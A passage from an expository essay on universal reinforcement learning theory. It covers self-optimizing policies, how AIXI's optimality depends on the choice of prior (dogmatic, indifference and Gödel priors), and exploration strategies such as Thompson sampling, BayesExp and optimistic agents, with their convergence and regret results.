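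A self-optimizing policy can exist even when the environments depend on the whole history, as long as the agent can recover from its mistakes. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) proves that such a policy exists for any countable class of *value-stable* environments. Roughly, these are environments where an agent can return to the best level of reward after any run of bad actions, in a time that is negligible compared with the time already spent. An earlier version, *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, explains the policy for deterministic environments. The agent adopts one environment as its working hypothesis and collects nearly the best reward possible under it. From time to time, it tries to obtain the higher average reward that another environment would offer, and rules that environment out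 if it fails. It spaces these attempts so that they reduce its average reward less and less.

### An agent that never stops

The average-reward theorem concerns a series of agents, each with a longer lifespan than the last, chosen in advance, rather than one agent that improves as it gets older. Hutter himself points out this awkward feature. The future-value version deals with a single agent.

The lemma also holds with posterior weights in place of prior weights. After a history h, the mixture-optimal policy's future regret in the true environment is at most the rival's posterior-weighted future regret divided by w(μ | h), the posterior weight of the true environment. This weight changes as the agent learns, and the bound would become useless if misleading observations could drive it to zero.

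To rule this out, Hutter follows the ratio of the prior weight to the posterior weight of the true environment:

w(μ) ÷ w(μ | h) = (probability of the percepts under ξ) ÷ (their probability under μ)

The ratio starts at 1 and rises when the evidence misleads the agent. Suppose the bridge is sound and the robot, starting from equal weights, listens for a creak. A sound bridge creaks with probability 0.2, and the mixture gives a creak a probability of 0.4. A creak raises the ratio to 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and silence lowers it to 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The expected ratio after listening is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, the same as before.

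The same happens at every step in every environment. The expected ratio after the next percept is the sum of each possible new ratio times that percept's probability under μ. This probability cancels the same factor in the ratio's denominator, which leaves the old ratio times a sum of probabilities under ξ, and that sum is at most 1. So under the true environment, the ratio is never expected to increase.

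Probability theorists call a quantity with no upward trend a *supermartingale*. Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale that cannot go below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. Since the ratio stays finite, the posterior weight of the true environment stays above zero. A standard inequality also shows that the chance of the ratio ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. If the robot starts with a weight of 0.5 on the true environment, the chance that this weight ever falls to 0.005 is therefore at most 1%.

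If the observations eventually distinguish an environment from the true one, that environment's posterior weight goes to zero, which helps the proof because the rival's regret in that environment no longer matters. If they do not, the environment keeps its weight. The proof therefore does not require the agent to identify the true environment.

### The condition on past actions

The future-value theorem compares the two policies from the same history, and the averaging agent's own actions produced that history. Hutter's theorem applies to a given sequence of past actions if the rival succeeds after that sequence. The averaging agent's actions are hard to predict, so a proof usually has to show that the rival succeeds after every possible sequence of actions, not just those the rival would have chosen itself.

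Kim and Lee define self-optimization relative to a *historic policy*, the policy that generated the past. A self-optimizing policy that takes over after the historic policy has acted for a long time must do almost as well from then on as an agent that knows the environment.

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts the return of each action from records of past returns, takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, if its class of predictors is rich enough, AIQI comes within any chosen margin of optimal on its own history. But it is not self-optimizing. Suppose it took over from an agent that had often opened a certain door but never walked through to the reward behind it. AIQI would predict no reward from opening the door because its predecessor never got one that way, even though AIQI itself could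 walk through.

### Two arms and a growing horizon

The condition on past actions also explains why the usual form of discounting causes trouble. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, or "arms", at each step. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 0.9 every time, with prior weight q, or 0 every time, and a single pull reveals which.

Staying with the first arm forever is worth 0.5. If the agent tries the second arm and it pays 0.9, the agent keeps pulling it, and the total value is 0.9. If it pays 0, the agent has lost one step and goes back to the first arm, which gives a value of 0.5γ. Trying the second arm is therefore worth

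0.9q + 0.5γ(1 − q)

This is more than 0.5 only if q is above 0.5(1 − γ) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5γ). The threshold is 1/9 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.012 for γ = 0.99.

An averaging agent with γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1 does not try the second arm at the first step. The first arm's reward gives it no information about the second, so at the next step its beliefs and horizon are unchanged and it makes the same choice. It therefore never tries the second arm, and if that arm pays 0.9, the agent's future regret is 0.4 at every step.

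Hutter's theorem does not rule this out, because its condition fails. A rival that tries the second arm at the start has no regret afterwards, but the relevant history contains only pulls of the first arm. A rival that takes over at step k loses 0.05 if it tries the second arm immediately and the arm gives a reward of 0, or 0.4 if it never tries the arm and the arm gives a reward of 0.9. Neither loss shrinks as k increases, and randomizing does not remove both, so no rival is self-optimizing on this history.

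A discount factor γ closer to 1 makes the short-term loss from trying the second arm matter less, but for any fixed γ below 1, there are values of q for which the agent never tries that arm. Its choice then always depends on its prior. More elaborate priors can block learning much more thoroughly.

The threshold disappears if the effective horizon grows without limit. Suppose the reward at step t has weight 1/t². The current step then has only about 1/t of the remaining weight, so a failed trial at step t loses about 0.5/t. If a rival takes over at step k and immediately tries the second arm, its loss goes to zero as k grows, whatever the agent did before. The condition therefore holds, and the averaging agent must eventually try the second arm for any positive q.

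The agent may delay trying the second arm, because each step of waiting reduces the loss from trying it. With q = 0.01, the agent first pulls that arm at about step 250. For small q, the wait is about 2.5/q steps.

Hutter's result for ergodic MDPs works in the same way. It requires the ratio between the weights of successive steps to approach 1, as it does for 1/t². The rival policy ignores everything that happened before step k, acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Since it ignores the past, it works after any sequence of actions. The random phase gets longer as k increases, so the estimates improve, but the phase takes up a shrinking share of the growing horizon.

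With geometric discounting, the most common kind in reinforcement learning, the ratio stays at γ, and the result does not apply. The agent may still catch up if it can get information without giving up reward, for instance if each pull also showed the other arm's reward. But Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) caution in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that there may not yet be any widely recognized classes of environments that allow self-optimizing policies under geometric discounting.

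### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues extend self-optimization to Self-AIXI, an agent that does not plan far ahead. AIXI searches through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts its own behaviour, using a second Bayes mixture made up of policies. At each step, it takes the action that would be best if it then went on to behave as predicted. As it observes its own choices, it updates these predictions, and the improvements can build on each other.

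Self-AIXI inherits the self-optimizing property from AIXI under an additional condition. The class of policies must contain a sequence that is self-optimizing for the environments, and Self-AIXI's predicted behaviour must be worth at least as much in the Bayes mixture as those policies, up to an error that shrinks to zero. This assumes much of what one would like to prove, namely that the agent's predicted behaviour becomes that good. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that any interesting classes satisfy all the assumptions.

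They also prove that Self-AIXI's value in the mixture converges to AIXI's, provided that errors in its policy do not matter much more after actions it would rarely take than after its usual ones. They conjectured that this condition holds except in some exotic classes. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture with a computable environment and a simplicity prior under which Self-AIXI never converges to the best policy for its own beliefs.

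Another gap concerned the class of policies, which must include Self-AIXI itself for the convergence proof to work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs such a class by giving programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers queries about programs that can themselves query it. Kim and Lee avoid the disputed condition by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, which causes a small permanent loss.

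## How much does the choice of prior cost?

The regret bound for the averaging agent contains the factor 1/w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. If that environment's shortest program is 20 bits long, AIXI's prior gives it a weight of 2^(−20), so the factor is about a million. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is then useful only if the rival policy's average regret is below a millionth. A system that uses the same mixture only to predict has a far better bound, since its total excess loss is at most ln(1/w(μ)), or about 14.

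### Why a predictor pays less

The prediction bound takes one step to prove. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w(μ)μ(x), so for any sequence of observations x

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) μ(x)

ln μ(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

A predictor's *log loss* on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the sequence. The second line therefore limits how much more the mixture loses than a predictor that knows μ. The limit is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and applies to the total loss over the whole sequence, however long. Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that the total expected squared error of the mixture's probabilities stays within the same limit. If μ has a weight of 2^(−20), the probability the mixture gives to any particular next symbol differs from μ's by more than 0.1 on at most about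 1,400 steps on average, even if the sequence never ends.

Nats and regret factors are different units, so it is fairer to count mistakes. Suppose a lock has 2^20 equally likely codes. A predictor that guesses the code one bit at a time, and sees the correct bit after each guess, makes at most 20 mistakes. An agent that enters whole codes learns only whether the lock opened. Whatever order it tries them in, it makes 1,048,575 mistakes if the right code comes last. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses an environment of this kind, where only one action earns a reward, to argue that no useful bound for an acting agent can depend on the environment's complexity alone.

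The factor 1/w is therefore not just the result of a careless proof. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies a class of N arbitrary environments without using a prior. Its algorithm repeatedly finds the policy whose value differs most between two environments that are still plausible, follows it for about one effective horizon, and discards an environment once the rewards have strayed too far from what that environment predicted. With high probability, the algorithm is close to optimal on all but about N log² N steps, times a factor that depends on the accuracy and the horizon. The paper also proves a lower bound that matches this except for logarithmic factors. If the N environments have equal weights, N is 1/w, so the number of steps that are not close to optimal grows roughly with 1/w even for an algorithm designed to explore.

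The difference arises because a weather forecaster finds out whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took. The mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones along the agent's actual path. But to choose well, the agent also needs accurate probabilities for the actions it didn't take, and those need not converge.

The choice of prior matters for AIXI because the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. If one machine can imitate another with a *compiler*, a fixed prefix of c bits, programs are at most c bits longer on the first machine than on the second. Switching machines adds at most 0.69c nats to the predictor's bound but can multiply the agent's bound by 2^c. In prediction, different simplicity priors also converge as the data accumulate, as Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*.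 Leike concludes that no comparable theorem is possible for AIXI.

Even an accurate prior can stop an agent from learning. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies people who choose in turn between two arms, each taking the one with the higher expected reward given everything seen so far. If the expected rewards start at 0.6 and 0.5, then with probability at least 0.1 nobody ever tries the second arm, even if the arms' true averages are drawn from the prior.

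The figure of 0.1 is the initial gap between the two expectations. The gap changes as results from the first arm come in, but its average stays at 0.1. People switch to the second arm only once the gap has fallen to zero or below, so the cases in which they never switch must contribute at least 0.1 to the average. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, these cases have a probability of at least 0.1. The people in this model do not plan ahead. An agent with a long horizon would explore more, but planning ahead does not help if the prior is bad enough.

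### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI follow any computable policy, however foolish. They call it the *dogmatic prior*. It takes three steps to build:

1. Choose a policy π and a small number ε.
2. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first deviation, every reward is 0.
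3. Form a new mixture ξ′ with a weight of 1/(1 + ε) on ν and ε/(1 + ε) on ξ.

Every computable environment still has positive weight in ξ′, because ξ contains them all. AIXI with this prior is therefore still Pareto-optimal and maximizes average value under ξ′.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so by Bayes' rule their weights do not change. With ε = 0.01, the weights are about 0.99 and 0.0099, respectively. If the agent deviates, it earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so deviating is worth at most 0.0099. Following π is worth the same in ν as in ξ, so its value in the mixture equals its value in ξ. As long as this value is more than 0.01, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

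Suppose π tells the robot to take the road, which yields 0.5 whether the bridge is sound or broken. Crossing the bridge deviates from π, so the robot expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from it. Inspecting the bridge also deviates from π. The robot could inspect it safely, as before, but never does, because it is almost certain that inspecting would end all reward.

The same change of prior barely affects a predictor, because no environment's weight falls by more than a factor of 101. This adds at most ln 101, or about 4.6 nats, to the total loss.

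Leike's thesis extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives no reward once the agent deviates. The prior moves nearly all of the original's weight to the twin. The agent can still learn which pair contains the true environment, but it can't learn which of the two is the true one without deviating from π.

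The agent stops following π only when the reward it expects from π falls to about ε. *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion of this result on the forum LessWrong, includes the example of an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid". Its operators could try to break the habit by withholding reward, but the commenter who proposed the example doubts this would work if ε is very small, because an occasional accidental reward might keep the agent's expected reward above ε.

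Leike and Hutter give examples of how a dogmatic prior can affect AIXI in ordinary tasks. If an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the corresponding prior also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. In a bandit problem, AIXI can stay forever on any arm with a positive expected reward, and in a Markov decision process it can stay in any loop with a positive expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues cite the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why AIXI does not generally converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment.

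### Two other bad priors

The *indifference prior* makes all actions equally good for an agent with a lifespan of m steps. Leike and Hutter construct it by redefining the universal machine. If the agent has two possible actions per step, every program on the new machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step. When a step's bit is 1, the machine replaces the agent's action with the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

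All strings of m bits have the same weight, so each action has an even chance of being swapped for the other. If the robot could only cross or take the road, and the bridge were known to be sound, each command would be worth 0.75, the average of 1.0 and 0.5. The robot can't learn the pattern of swaps, because the bit for one step doesn't help predict the next. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine has no programs of m bits or fewer. The proof doesn't apply if the agent lives longer than m steps.

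Leike's thesis adds a third example, the *Gödel prior*, which disables a computable relative of AIXI called AIXItl. AIXItl searches for policies that it can prove don't overestimate their own value, then follows the one with the highest estimate. Leike's altered machine first spends some steps looking for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a value estimate of 2, even though values cannot exceed 1.

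If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine gives the same outputs as the original. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the impossible estimate will never appear. AIXItl therefore cannot verify any policy when it uses Peano arithmetic for its proofs, however much time it has. The weights of the environments haven't changed, so the failure comes only from the way the machine is written.

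### What this does to intelligence scores

A policy's Legg–Hutter intelligence is its value in the mixture, so it depends on the prior in the same way. Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the class includes one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. For a fixed prior, AIXI by definition gets the highest score, and an agent that uses the same mixture to minimize reward gets the lowest.

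Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a different prior can score almost as badly as the policy that minimizes the score. No computer can run that policy exactly, but a computable policy can store its actions for the first k steps and then do anything. If rewards are discounted and k is large enough, the later steps hardly affect the score. A dogmatic prior built around this computable policy makes AIXI copy it for those k steps. Every AIXI is the most intelligent agent by the measure based on its own prior, but it may be close to the least intelligent by a measure based on another prior.

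It is even easier to keep the agent fixed and change the measure. For any AIXI agent, the measure can put a weight of 0.99 on an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI takes, and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while the best policy scores at least 0.99. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some prior.

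Genewein and colleagues argue that algorithmic information theory motivates the universal prior from first principles. This is a reason to favour simple environments over complex ones, but it doesn't determine which universal machine to use for measuring simplicity. The prior's definition starts from a fixed universal machine, as in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), and the dogmatic prior belongs to the same family as the ordinary one.

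### How few bits separate a good machine from a bad one

Requiring short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and a trusted reference machine might exclude the bad machines. Leike calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths for all three examples. In the table, K is the length in bits of the shortest description on the reference machine, and each entry in the middle column also includes a constant.

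| Bad prior | Bits to run the bad machine on the reference machine | Bits to run the reference machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(reference machine) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic | K(reference machine) + K(π) + K(ε) | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(reference machine) + K(Peano arithmetic) | 0 |

For an agent that lives 1,000 steps, the indifference prior needs a compiler of up to 1,000 bits, so a limit on compiler length could plausibly exclude it. The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. With ε = 0.01, its value in the right-hand column is 7 bits, and its value in the middle column is also small if the policy is simple, such as "do nothing" or "always take the road". Describing the reward minimizer's first k actions may take many more bits, so a limit on compiler length might prevent the lowest scores while still allowing an agent that does nothing. The test doesn't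 help with the Gödel prior in the right-hand direction, because the two machines already compute the same function.

Such a test would also need a trusted reference machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the original choice to the choice of that machine.

### The search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by weighting each universal machine according to how easily the others can simulate it. He starts with a string of a million random bits. A simple machine given random input produces this string with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints the string when its input is 0 and imitates the first machine when its input begins with 1. This machine is also universal, but it produces the string with probability above one half.

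The second machine can imitate the first with one extra bit, but the first needs about a million bits to imitate the second. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He defined a random walk over machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to a machine that the current one then imitates. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, they would measure how natural each machine is.

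Müller proved that the walk does not settle into stable frequencies. It may enter an endless chain of machines, each imitating the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, and never come back. He compares this to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but then one has to justify the restriction.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Renaming all the possible outputs turns one set of universal machines into another in which the machines imitate each other just as easily. We therefore can't tell from the relations between the machines which set of names is right, so he expects any other attempt to leave at least this ambiguity. Even if the walk had settled, it might not have ruled out the dogmatic machines, because a dogmatic machine for a simple policy contains nothing like the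 million random bits that make Müller's bad machine hard to imitate.

Some participants in the LessWrong discussion expect an ordinary programming language such as C++ to be safe, because the bad examples come from machines built to cause trouble. That is plausible, and I know of no one who has found a dogmatic prior by accident in a language designed for other purposes. But it hasn't been proved, as the participants acknowledge.

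### Symmetric priors and a supervised start

Leike and Hutter mention another restriction, a "symmetric" prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores one half. One way to build such a prior is to give each environment the same weight as a mirror image in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. Threats and promises then balance before the agent has seen anything, but may not balance afterwards.

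For example, suppose the robot chooses its route again at every step, and two environments each have a prior probability of 49.5%. In one, the road gives a reward of 0.4 and leaving it ends all reward. In the other, the road gives 0.6 and leaving it brings a reward of 1 forever. With γ = 0.8, the robot's best plan for this pair is to try the road first and leave it only if the reward is 0.6. This plan has an average value of 0.66. If the road gives 0.4, the robot becomes at least 98% certain that leaving would end all reward. It then stays on the road forever, even if the bridge is sound and would give a reward of 1.

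A supervised learning phase addresses the problem more directly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that even a bound as large as 2^K becomes useful if the agent's early experience contains enough information about the true environment. If this experience raises the environment's weight from 2^(−20) to 1/8, the factor in the later regret bound falls from about a million to 8. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposes a "pure learning" phase in which an operator overrides the agent's actions. A single forced inspection that does not end all reward would refute the simplest dogmatic environment.

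Another participant replies that the supervised phase can only rule out hypotheses the operator is willing to test. A prior might put a large weight on a world like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No acceptable training would test that. The dogmatic construction can also be adjusted to survive the training, by punishing only deviations that come after the phase ends. A supervised start therefore helps if the prior is already reasonable about what the operator leaves untested, but no one in the discussion defined such a prior.

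### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

If an agent faces many related tasks, a designer can estimate the prior from the earlier ones. An agent that starts with more precise knowledge should lose less while learning. *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation* (2024) derives a regret bound for an agent that draws a model from its posterior and acts as if that model were true, and this bound falls as the variance of the prior falls.

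*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) uses the same type of agent with priors learned across tasks, and proves regret guarantees for finite-horizon Markov decision processes. It also warns against overconfidence, because if the prior variance is too small, the prior dominates and the data no longer matter.

These results concern a much milder problem than the dogmatic prior. The tasks come in episodes of fixed length, so a disastrous action can ruin at most the rest of one episode. The 2024 bound is also an average over the prior, so it is informative only if the prior describes the tasks well. A learned prior is further limited by the data available to learn it from. For example, a robot that took the road at a hundred earlier rivers has learned nothing about bridges.

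There is still no comparable method for fully general agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, notes that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are hard to prove in this setting because the usual simplifying assumptions are unavailable.

### Accepting that optimality is relative

The remaining reply treats the prior as part of the problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a view on which AIXI is optimal by construction, much as statisticians accept the Bayesian solution to a bandit problem once they agree on a uniform prior. On this view, comparing AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment only measures how much harder the task is without that knowledge. Leike accepts that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a prior, but he writes that his results seriously challenge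 Hutter's expectation that it would be universally optimal.

An example from the LessWrong discussion supports the relative view. Two theories of physics fit everything observed so far, and an experiment could distinguish them, but if the first theory is true, the experiment will destroy the universe. The decision to run it has to depend on how probable the first theory is. No fixed rate of exploration would be right for every prior, and an agent with the right prior would not need one.

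This is coherent, but it changes what a designer can conclude from the optimality theorems. The robot that never inspects the bridge is also optimal relative to its prior. To know whether an averaging agent will behave sensibly, the designer has to examine the prior, including the weights on events the agent will never observe.

### What holds under every prior

Even under a dogmatic prior, an agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value with probability one. This *on-policy* convergence applies to AIXI's own policy in particular. The robot on the road, for example, correctly expects 0.5. Its errors all concern actions it does not take, so accurate predictions are no evidence of a good prior.

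The earlier optimality result for ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon also holds for any positive weights, because the dogmatic environment is not in that class. Leike stresses that every environment in the agent's mixture must be ergodic, not just the true one. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, so the result does not apply to AIXI even when the true environment is a simple bandit problem.

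Within such a class, the prior affects how long learning takes, and it can still take a very long time. In the earlier average-reward example, the simple rival's regret per step was m^(−1/3) over a lifespan of m steps. If the true environment has a weight of 2^(−20), the bound on the averaging agent's regret doesn't fall to 0.1 until m reaches about 10^21.

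## Can extra exploration undo a bad prior, and at what risk?

An averaging agent with a dogmatic prior never corrects its beliefs, because only the actions it avoids could refute them. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Several agents built this way eventually act almost optimally in every environment of a very large class, whatever positive weights they initially give those environments. But an agent that tries everything will also try traps, which are actions whose harm it can't undo.

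### Why the averaging agent stops exploring

Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI would eventually act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. Orseau disproved this for every fixed prior in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010). Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. This surprised them because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration against reward in a principled way.

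*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example in which an agent has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior gives probability 1/2 to the second button never working and 1/4 to its working from the start, and spreads the rest over later starting times. With γ = 0.9, trying the second button at the start is worth 0.59 on average, so some early exploration is worthwhile.

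Suppose the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will never work is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. As in the earlier example with two arms, waiting doesn't change this, so the agent never tries again. If the second button starts working at step 1,000, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

### Three ways to become optimal

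An agent's future regret is the best value available from its current history minus the value of its own policy from there. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its future regret goes to zero in every environment of the class, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of its future regret over all steps so far goes to zero. In random environments, both definitions require this convergence with probability one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses a third version, *asymptotic optimality in mean*, in which the expected future regret at step t goes to zero as t grows. Hutter's self-optimizing property is stricter because it requires convergence after any past actions, not just those the policy would take.

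A policy can be weakly optimal without being optimal in mean. For example, a policy that pulls the better of two arms except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 bad pulls in a million steps. Its average future regret tends to zero, but its regret at those steps never shrinks.

The reverse is also possible. Divide time into blocks, each as long as all the earlier ones together, and suppose an agent acts badly throughout the nth block with probability 1/n, independently of the other blocks. The chance of bad behaviour at each step goes to zero over time, so the agent is optimal in mean. But it still acts badly in infinitely many blocks, and by the end of each of them it has acted badly for at least half of its steps so far.

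Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discounting is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must then reach a step T after which it never plays "down" enough times in a row to use up a quarter of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.99, that would take 29 steps.

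A second environment differs from the first only in that, after step T, it gives a reward of 1 forever to any agent that plays "down" for such a stretch. The policy never does, so it can't tell the two environments apart and earns at most 0.5 when about 0.75 is available.

This argument need not apply to a randomized policy, which can explore for long stretches infinitely often even though the probability of exploring at any particular step goes to zero. Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomized policy is strongly optimal. Cohen and colleagues describe a randomized agent called Inq that is strongly optimal under geometric discounting and similar kinds.

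Weak optimality is also impossible for any computable deterministic policy, because some computable environment rewards exactly the actions the policy doesn't take. Even incomputable policies fail if step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. Finding a reward may then require exploring for as long as the agent has already lived, and repeated explorations of that length use up too much of its time. Nearly the same discounting helped the averaging agent in ergodic MDPs, where exploration needed a shrinking share of the growing horizon, but it doesn't help here because the necessary exploration grows as fast as the horizon.

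Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy for deterministic environments with geometric discounting. The policy acts on the first environment in a list that fits the history so far. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of about log n random actions. Over a million steps, this amounts to about 14 bursts and roughly 100 steps of exploration. The bursts have to get longer because an environment can require any number of correct actions in a row before it reveals a reward.

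### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues study a simpler agent that uses its prior to decide what to test. The method is known as *Thompson sampling* or *posterior sampling*, and William Thompson proposed it for bandits in 1933. The general version repeats three steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
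3. Update the weights and draw again.

The share of discount weight left outside the horizon shrinks over time, so the agent gradually looks further ahead. Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class that contains the true environment. The proof gives no rate of convergence.

With both the averaging agent and the Thompson-sampling agent, the weight of the true environment doesn't go to zero, and any other environment that keeps its weight must eventually make the same predictions about what the agent will observe. For the averaging agent, this agreement covers only the actions it takes. A Thompson-sampling agent always has some chance of drawing any of these surviving environments and following the policy that is best in that environment. In the long run, the environments must therefore agree about the results of each other's best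 policies, because otherwise they would disagree about the agent's future observations.

Suppose the true environment is μ and the agent draws ρ, with best policies π_μ and π_ρ. Late in the agent's life, with high probability,

V⋆(μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V⋆(ρ) = V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

where all values start from the current history. The approximate equalities hold because μ and ρ agree about both policies, and the inequality holds because no policy beats the best one in ρ. The policy π_ρ is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, even if ρ is false.

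This overcomes the dogmatic prior. With a weight of 0.99 on the environment that punishes leaving the road, the robot draws a different environment about once in 100 draws. If it draws every 14 steps, the horizon for γ = 0.8, the first such draw takes about 1,400 steps on average. If the best policy for that environment is to leave the road, the robot leaves, and any reward it then receives rules out the dogmatic environment.

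Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In a counterexample from the same paper, a reward may become available at an unknown time at the end of a two-step detour, so the agent has to keep checking. If γ = 0.8 and the reward is still unavailable, turning back after the first step is worth 0.40, while going on is worth at most 0.32. The agent goes on because any environment that makes the first step worthwhile also makes the second worthwhile. Its future regret is therefore at least 0.08 infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 proof covers only convergence in mean and leaves weak optimality open.

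The method can also explore badly in the short run. At the river, a Thompson-sampling robot never inspects the bridge, because it acts as if it knew the bridge's condition, and inspecting is then never the best action. With equal weights, it crosses half the time and takes the road half the time, which earns an average of 0.75 if the bridge is sound and 0.25 if it is broken. Inspecting before choosing earns more in both cases (0.8 and 0.4), so the robot's policy is not Pareto-optimal.

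Leike and colleagues describe a more extreme case with many arms. One arm is known to give slightly less than 1, one unknown arm gives 1, and all the others give 0. With 1,000 unknown arms, a known arm that gives 0.99, and 1,000 steps, an averaging agent stays on the known arm and loses 10 in total. A Thompson-sampling agent that redraws at every step searches for the perfect arm and loses about 500.

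### Exploring for information or out of optimism

Tor Lattimore's *BayesExp* agent normally follows the mixture-optimal policy. When it expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty about the environment by more than a threshold, it spends one effective horizon maximizing that expected reduction, called *information gain*. The threshold falls over time, but if the prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, the agent can't keep gaining information at a fixed rate, so it explores less and less often. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

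Inq works similarly but explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it could learn from explorations of various lengths. Simpler schedules do not work in such a large class of environments. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may miss an event that it can see only at increasingly rare times.

BayesExp learns about parts of the environment that don't affect reward, whereas Thompson sampling tests only policies that would be best in some plausible environment. During an exploratory burst, BayesExp also ignores how much reward it gives up to get information. With equal weights on the two bridges, inspecting and crossing would each give it one bit of information, so it would not prefer inspecting.

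*Optimistic* agents choose the policy with the highest value in any environment they still consider plausible. Good outcomes confirm the optimism, and bad ones rule out the environment in which the agent expected to do well. Cohen and colleagues note that this simpler method is weakly optimal in a restricted set of environments. An optimistic robot at the river crosses the bridge without inspecting it as long as the bridge might be sound.

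*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reported the first experiments with most of these agents, comparing them on small grids. An agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall, and a tile with a reward dispenser gave 100 points with a fixed probability. Even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to list, so the agents either knew everything except the dispensers' locations or kept separate beliefs about each tile. They planned by random simulation, looking a limited number of steps ahead. An agent could waste a lot of time in these grids, but it could not make a permanent mistake.

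### Regret when mistakes can be undone

Asymptotic optimality measures only what the agent loses from its current position. To limit the agent's total regret from the first step, Leike and colleagues need an assumption about the environment. They call an environment *recoverable* if the lasting harm from bad behaviour eventually becomes negligible. More exactly, suppose one agent follows the best policy throughout, while another follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one. The difference between their expected future values at step t must go to zero as t grows.

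Under three conditions, a policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so its undiscounted regret per step goes to zero. The environment must be recoverable, the discount weights must be positive and decreasing, and the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. If the horizon grew as fast as the agent's age, the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

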